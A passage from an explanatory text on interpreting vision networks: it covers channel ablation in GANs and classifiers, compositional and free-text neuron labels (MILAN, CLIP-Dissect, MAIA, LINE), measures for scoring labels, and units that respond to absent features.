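But these experiments don't fully test the labels. They show that the network needs a certain channel to recognise ski resorts, and that Network Dissection's best-matching label for it is "snow". The channel may also respond to white walls or overcast skies, and those responses may be part of why the network needs it. To check, one could sort the ski-resort photographs by how much snow they show and see whether removing the channel hurts recognition more in the snowier ones.

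### Switching objects off in a generator

When a network generates images, researchers can look in those images for the object a channel's label names. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns without labels by competing with a second network that is trained to distinguish its images from real photographs.

They used a segmentation network to mark the objects in the generated pictures and matched each channel to them, much as in Network Dissection. Then they forced a set of channels *U* on, which gives the picture *x<sub>i</sub>*, and off, which gives *x<sub>a</sub>*. The average causal effect on an object *c* is

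$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_a)]$$

where *s<sub>c</sub>* marks the pixels that show *c*, and 𝔼 is the average over pictures and positions. If trees cover 20% of the pixels with the channels on and 2% with them off, the effect is 0.18. They divide this by the object's usual share of the pixels, so that rare objects can be compared with common ones.

Bau and colleagues switched off sets of 20 of 512 channels in a generator trained on conference rooms. Depending on the set, this removed most of the people, curtains or windows. Tables and chairs became smaller or sparser but rarely disappeared. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator has learned that a conference room must have chairs. It may also use more than 20 channels to produce chairs.

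Bau and colleagues tested the labels most directly in their 2020 study. In a generator of church pictures, they used only the IoU to choose the 20 channels that best matched trees. Removing those channels reduced the area of trees by 53.3% over 10,000 pictures and left the buildings unchanged. Where a tree had hidden part of a church, the new picture showed walls and windows. The labels had correctly picked out channels that cause trees to appear, but almost half of the tree area remained, so other channels also contribute.

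When 20 door channels were forced on, the network added doors to buildings, especially where there was already a window, and each door's size and style suited its building. The same channels produced almost no doors in trees or the sky. Whether a door appears therefore also depends on the surroundings, which later layers combine with the signal from the "door" channels.

Bau and colleagues also identified 20 channels by eye that were active where pictures had visible flaws. Removing these channels lowered the FID from 43.16 to 27.14 (a lower FID means the pictures are closer to real photographs). Removing 20 random channels left it at 43.17, so the improvement came from the choice of channels and not from removing channels in general.

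These results are stronger evidence for labels than the ablations in classifiers, but they apply to generators. A generator's channels help produce the image, so removing one can delete an object from it. A classifier receives a finished photograph, so removing a channel can change the class scores but not whether the photograph contains a lamp.

### Explaining one prediction

The makers of Network Dissection also used labelled channels to explain why a classifier gave a particular answer. They used the linear classifier for human actions that they had trained on the last convolutional layer of the Places ResNet-152. Its input from each channel is one number *x<sub>n</sub>*, the total of the activation map, so the score for an action is a plain sum:

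$$s = \sum_n w_n x_n$$

Suppose the channels for "person", "river" and "sofa" have activations of 4, 3 and 1, and their weights for "fishing" are 0.5, 0.4 and −0.6. They contribute 2, 1.2 and −0.6, for a score of 2.6. Removing the river channel would lower the score by exactly 1.2, so in this layer we can calculate the effect of an ablation without running it.

For one photograph that the classifier correctly labelled "fishing", the largest contributions came from channels for person, tree, river and water. For a "gardening" photograph they came from person, arm, plate and potted plant. The classifier mistook another gardening photograph for "cutting vegetables", partly because a table channel had responded to the ground.

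The contributions are exact, but a label may not describe what its channel responded to. For example, there was probably no plate in the garden, and the channel labelled "plate" may have responded to something round. With 2,048 channels, the four largest contributions may also make up only a small part of the score. The published cases are examples, so they don't show how often such explanations are right.

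### What ablation can miss

A channel's information can matter even if removing the channel does no damage. Suppose two channels detect beds and a later unit takes the larger of their responses. The signal is lost only if both channels are removed. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, warn that such redundancy can make an important property look useless. Removing several channels together reduces the problem. Zhou and colleagues took the channels whose removal most harmed a class and removed them one after another. Accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points after five channels and more than 40 after ten, while removing random channels had almost no effect.

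The opposite error is also possible. Ablation may produce activations that never occurred in training, so accuracy may fall because the next layer's input is unusual rather than because the missing information mattered. Morcos and colleagues compared two ways of removing a channel in the CIFAR-10 network. Fixing it at its average activation map did more damage than setting it to zero. One likely reason is that a channel after a ReLU is often at zero, whereas the same average response to every photograph is unusual. The amount of damage therefore depends partly on the value researchers substitute.

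Leavitt and Morcos also object that ablation removes a channel from a network that was trained with it, so it cannot show whether the network needed to learn such a channel. They therefore added the average class selectivity of all units, multiplied by a number α, to the quantity that training maximises. A negative α discourages selectivity and a positive one encourages it.

Without this term, an 18-layer ResNet trained on a reduced version of ImageNet had an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6%. With α = −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6%. With α = −3, selectivity was 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the term. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest positive α they tried, and at α = 5 accuracy was about 25%. Selectivity might have shifted into combinations of units, so they also searched for the most class-selective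 combinations, but these became less selective too.

This is good evidence that a network can do without units devoted to single classes, but not that an ordinary network makes no use of the ones it has. The ski-resort experiment tested whether an ordinary network uses them. A network could also become less class-selective and still keep its lamp detector, since many kinds of room have lamps.

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes a stricter test. If the network needs a unit that detects curves, removing it should lower accuracy on images of round objects, and removing a more selective unit should lower it more. If the network relies more on combinations of units, removing the direction that represents curves should do more damage than removing any single unit. The classifier experiments above did not make this comparison. Zhou and colleagues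 showed that channels matter more to particular classes than random directions do, but a direction chosen to represent beds might matter more than the bed channel.

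## How well does one label cover everything a channel does?

An ablation can show that a network depends on a channel, but not that the channel's label describes it well. Network Dissection labels each channel with one word from a fixed list and considers only the strongest 0.5% of responses. Each of these three restrictions can hide part of what a channel does, and later researchers have tried to remove them all.

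### Formulas instead of single words

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept Broden's labels and the 0.5% mask but replaced the single word with a logical formula. For example, "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" covers every pixel labelled as water or river, except those also labelled blue. They searched for the formula with the highest IoU.

It can't try them all. With 1,105 concepts and three ways to attach the next one (OR, AND, AND NOT), there are already about 12 billion formulas of three concepts. Mu and Andreas therefore use a beam search:

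1. Score every single concept, as Network Dissection does, and keep the best ten.
2. Attach every concept to each of these ten in every way, and score the results.
3. Keep the best ten new formulas and repeat until they reach the maximum length.

This search can miss the best formula. If two concepts score badly alone but well together, neither is among the first ten, so the program never combines them. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) presents a search that always finds the best formula, because it skips only formulas that provably cannot have the highest score.

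Mu and Andreas applied their method to the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. The average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept per channel to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Network Dissection named one channel "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula that also included pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields, but excluded football fields, raised this to 0.17, so the channel apparently responds to sports fields in general.

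Some of this gain is simple arithmetic. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, warn that longer formulas can raise the IoU artificially. Suppose a formula has an IoU of 0.05, and OR adds a concept that doesn't overlap with it. If the new concept has *b* pixels, *i* of them inside the mask, the shared area grows by *i* and the combined area by *b* − *i*. The score therefore rises whenever

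$$\frac{i}{b-i} > 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{i}{b} > 0.048$$

A concept improves the formula if as few as 5% of its pixels lie in the mask. An unrelated concept would have about 0.5% of its pixels there, so the concept must be related to the channel, but the relation can be weak.

Mu and Andreas also inspected 128 channels by hand. They judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. In about a third of the meaningful cases, the concepts shared a visual pattern but no obvious meaning. One channel's formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", and Mu and Andreas concluded that the channel detects vertical rails, which Broden doesn't label. A formula can help reveal a concept missing from the labels, but a person still has to identify it.

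### Words from outside the list

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, which describes units in free text. Its makers showed people the 15 images that most excited a unit, with the relevant regions highlighted, and asked what the regions had in common. Three people described each of about 20,000 units from seven networks. The researchers then trained a captioning network on these descriptions and used it to score a description *d* for a new unit with top image regions *E*:

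$$\text{score}(d) = \log p(d \mid E) - 0.2\,\log p(d)$$

The first term is higher when people are more likely to describe these regions as *d*, and the second is higher when they rarely use *d* for other units. Suppose "an object" has a probability of 0.10 both for these regions and for units in general, while "splashes of water" has probabilities of 0.06 and 0.001. The scores are −1.84 and −1.43, so the more specific description scores higher although it is less probable for these regions.

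On an AlexNet trained on Places, MILAN's descriptions matched people's descriptions better than Network Dissection's labels did (0.37 against 0.21 on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning). The formulas scored only 0.02, partly because people don't write long logical formulas. MILAN also made clear mistakes, such as describing a unit that responds to yellow and green animals, food and instruments as "noodle dishes", and missing the cupcakes in a unit that responds to dog faces and cupcakes.

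One experiment tested whether MILAN's descriptions were accurate enough to be useful. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on ten classes and wrote the correct class name in the corner of half the training photographs. Its accuracy was 58.8% on test photographs with random names in the corner, compared with 69.9% without the misleading names. MILAN's descriptions of 300 units mentioned text, words or letters. Removing 13 of these units raised accuracy by 4.9 points, while removing units regardless of their descriptions raised it by less than one point. The gain fell to 3.1 points when the researchers did not use the misleading photographs to decide when to stop removing units.

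Unlike MILAN, *CLIP-Dissect* needs no human descriptions, because CLIP matches words to images. Oikarinen and Weng let it choose from 20,000 common English words. Its score, much like MILAN's, favours words that fit the unit's top images but not those of other units. They tested it on 267 outputs of a Places network, each for a class whose name appears in Broden. Using the same list of words, *CLIP-Dissect* found the exact name for 58% of these outputs and Network Dissection for 44%, although only Network Dissection used the hand-made labels.

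*CLIP-Dissect* labelled five layers of a ResNet-50 in about four minutes, while Network Dissection took more than four hours. Its descriptions come from a large vocabulary, but they were a good match for 65.5% of 500 randomly chosen units. The method also ignores where in the image a channel responds, and in practice it uses only the 100 images that activate the channel most.

All of these methods use a fixed set of images. MAIA, which Shaham and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a language model that can also process images and run experiments on a unit. According to Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) in *LINE*, it has tools to select images that excite the unit, generate new ones and edit existing ones. If a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, for example, MAIA can remove the branch and check whether the response falls.

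MAIA's main disadvantage is cost. *AnyBottle* (2026) calls it affordable for a handful of features but impractical for the thousands in a sparse autoencoder. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reran MAIA with a newer language model, and MAIA gave no description at the first attempt for about 10 units in a ResNet-50 and 20 in a vision transformer.

### The weaker responses

A unit may respond strongly to one thing and moderately to another. For example, a unit might give 8 for each of two photographs of white dogs, 4 for each of four photographs of other dogs, and 0 for a photograph of a car and one of a tree. If we look only at its strongest responses, the best label is "white dog", which leaves out four of the six photographs it responds to.

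La Rosa and colleagues divide a unit's non-zero responses into several ranges and search for a formula for each one. If a unit responds at around 8 to white dogs and around 4 to other dogs, the formulas would be "white dog" for the higher range and "dog AND NOT white" for the lower. With five ranges, ten-concept formulas and a beam of ten, this would take at least 5 × 9 × 10 = 450 times as long as Network Dissection. They save time by first estimating the highest IoU each formula could reach, which needs much less computation, and skipping formulas that can't beat the best one found so far. They found that networks use several of these ranges when they classify an image.

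In 2024, Oikarinen and Weng proposed linear explanations, which describe a unit as a weighted sum of concepts over its whole range of responses. The unit in the example is 4 × dog + 4 × white dog, which gives exactly 8 for white dogs, 4 for other dogs and 0 for everything else.

Weak responses can also lead to ambiguous interpretations, according to Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*. The researchers leave out units whose strongest responses hardly stand out from the rest.

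### How to judge a label

The eight photographs also show why researchers can disagree about whether a label is good. Another unit, unit A, might give 8 for the two white dogs and 0 for everything else. Someone could label both unit A and the unit above (unit B) "dog". Both units respond most strongly to the two white dogs, so we count each as active only for those.

Both active photographs show dogs, so the precision is 1, but only two of the six dogs make the unit active, so the recall is 0.33. (In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng use the two words the other way round.)

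| Measure for the label "dog" | Unit A (8, 0, 0) | Unit B (8, 4, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Recall | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| IoU | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Correlation | 0.33 | 0.82 |

The first three measures can't tell the units apart, because they treat every response as either active or inactive. The correlation can. Let *a<sub>i</sub>* be the unit's response to photograph *i*, and let *c<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if the label fits the photograph and 0 if not. With μ for the average, σ for the standard deviation and *n* for the number of photographs, the correlation is

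$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{(a_i-\mu_a)(c_i-\mu_c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

For unit B, the average response is 4 and the average of *c* is 0.75. Each white dog contributes (8 − 4) × (1 − 0.75) = 1, each other dog contributes 0, and the car and the tree contribute (0 − 4) × (0 − 0.75) = 3 each. The contributions total 8 over the eight images, so their average is 1. The standard deviations are 2.83 and 0.43, so *r* = 1/(2.83 × 0.43) = 0.82. "White dog" also gives 0.82, so it fits unit B as well as "dog" does. For unit A, "white dog" scores 1.

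Oikarinen, Yan and Weng compared 18 measures that researchers have used or could use to score how well a label fits a unit, and devised two tests for them. The first test randomly removes half of the correct labels, which imitates a label that is too narrow, such as "white poodle" for unit A. The second adds as many random labels as there are correct ones, which imitates a label that is too broad. A good measure should give a lower score in both cases.

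Only five of the 18 measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 (which combines precision and recall) and a measure related to average precision. Precision on its own never fell when wrong labels were added. This is a problem for the common practice of showing people a unit's top images and asking whether the label fits, because that measures only precision. Bau and colleagues used this method to check Network Dissection's names.

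Recall alone has the opposite weakness, and so in practice does the mean activation difference, which is a unit's average response to images that fit the label minus its average response to all other images. Suppose a unit's response is 8 for the only ten white dogs in 10,000 photographs and 0 for the rest. The label "white dog" scores 8. A label that covers only five of these dogs scores 7.996, because the other five raise the average for the remaining 9,995 photographs to just 0.004. The score barely falls, even though the label leaves half of the unit's responses unexplained.

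In a second comparison, using units whose meaning is known, such as class outputs, correlation was the best measure at ranking correct labels above wrong ones. This is good evidence for correlation, although hidden units may respond to more complicated mixtures than class outputs do.

### Labels that researchers check with generated images

The *CoSy* (2024) benchmark uses an image generator to make pictures of a label, then compares the unit's responses to these pictures with its responses to reference images. Its two scores are the mean activation difference and the AUC, which is the probability that a picture of the label activates the unit more than a reference image does.

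Zaigrajew and colleagues built a labelling method called LINE. A language model proposes a label for a unit, an image generator makes five pictures from the label, and the unit's average response to them becomes the label's score. The language model is then given the scores and proposes another label, ten times in all. In one case the first label was "pool table" and the final one was "weightlifting", which activated the unit more strongly. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, LINE's labels had an average AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.87 for *CLIP-Dissect*.

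This comparison favours LINE, because LINE chooses labels by nearly the same test that the benchmark applies. Zaigrajew and colleagues also measured the correlation between the unit's responses to images and an image-text model's scores for how well the label fits each image. On the same network, the average correlation was only about 0.08 for LINE and 0.03 for *CLIP-Dissect*. On both Places networks, LINE had the highest AUC, but an earlier method, Describe-and-Dissect, had a higher correlation.

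A label can have a high AUC and a low correlation. If pictures of what the label names excite a unit more than 97% of ordinary photographs do, the AUC is 0.97. But in a set of 50,000 photographs, the other 1,500 excite the unit at least as much, and the label may not fit any of them. The image-text model's scores are also imprecise, which lowers the correlation even for a correct label.

Ji and colleagues test proposed labels with generated images and reject those that fail. For one unit in a ResNet-18, pictures of "curly dense coat" excited the unit strongly 98% of the time, while pictures of small round whiskers, another proposed label, did so only 26% of the time. On a ResNet-50, the labels they kept averaged about 86%, compared with 58% for *CLIP-Dissect* and 45% for Network Dissection, but a high rate is expected once the labels that fail this test are removed. For class outputs, where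 the right name is known, their labels were no closer to it than those of *CLIP-Dissect*.

Generating pictures from a label can test whether the thing it names excites the unit, but not whether anything else does. The label "dog faces" would pass this test for the unit that responds to both dog faces and cupcakes. Also showing people the images that excite the unit most would probably reveal the cupcakes, so the two checks are more useful together than alone.

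### Units that respond when something is missing

A unit can also respond more strongly because something is absent. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, give the example of the class "Irish setter", a dog with a red coat. A network can use the absence of a spaniel's snout to distinguish it from similar breeds. A unit that computed 5 × (red coat) − 4 × (spaniel snout) would give 5 for a setter and 1 for a spaniel with a red coat.

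Most of the methods covered so far would miss the unit's response to spaniel snouts. The images that excite it most show red coats and no spaniels, and a synthesised image that maximises the response will leave the snout out. A saliency map can only mark pixels in the photograph, and photographs of setters don't contain spaniel snouts. Generated pictures of "red coat" would excite the unit, so the label would pass that check too.

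Hesse and colleagues point out that a formula with NOT describes only where the mask and the concept fail to overlap. If the water that excites a unit always lies in forests, where it looks green or brown, then "AND NOT blue" will raise the IoU even if blue has no effect on the unit. Finding out whether blue matters requires changing the colour. Mu and Andreas did a similar test with a unit for water that isn't blue, which contributes to the class "swimming hole". When they made the water in a photograph blue, the prediction changed to "grotto" in several networks. This fits the formula, although it tests the prediction and not the unit's own response.

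According to Hesse and colleagues, linear explanations have a related weakness in networks with ReLUs. These explanations use the responses after the ReLU, which are 0 both for photographs that suppress the unit and for photographs that have no effect on it.

Hesse and colleagues propose two changes to existing methods. The first is to compute the map for "Irish setter" on photographs of other classes, where a negative value on a spaniel's snout shows that the snout lowers the score. The second is to search for the image that gives the lowest response before the ReLU, instead of the highest. Olah and colleagues had already made such images in 2017, but to show the range of a unit's responses, not to find what suppresses it. Both changes are easy to make, but a person still has to name what the resulting pictures show. The minimised image also shows only one extreme, and Geirhos and colleagues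 proved that a unit's two extremes together reveal little about its responses in between.
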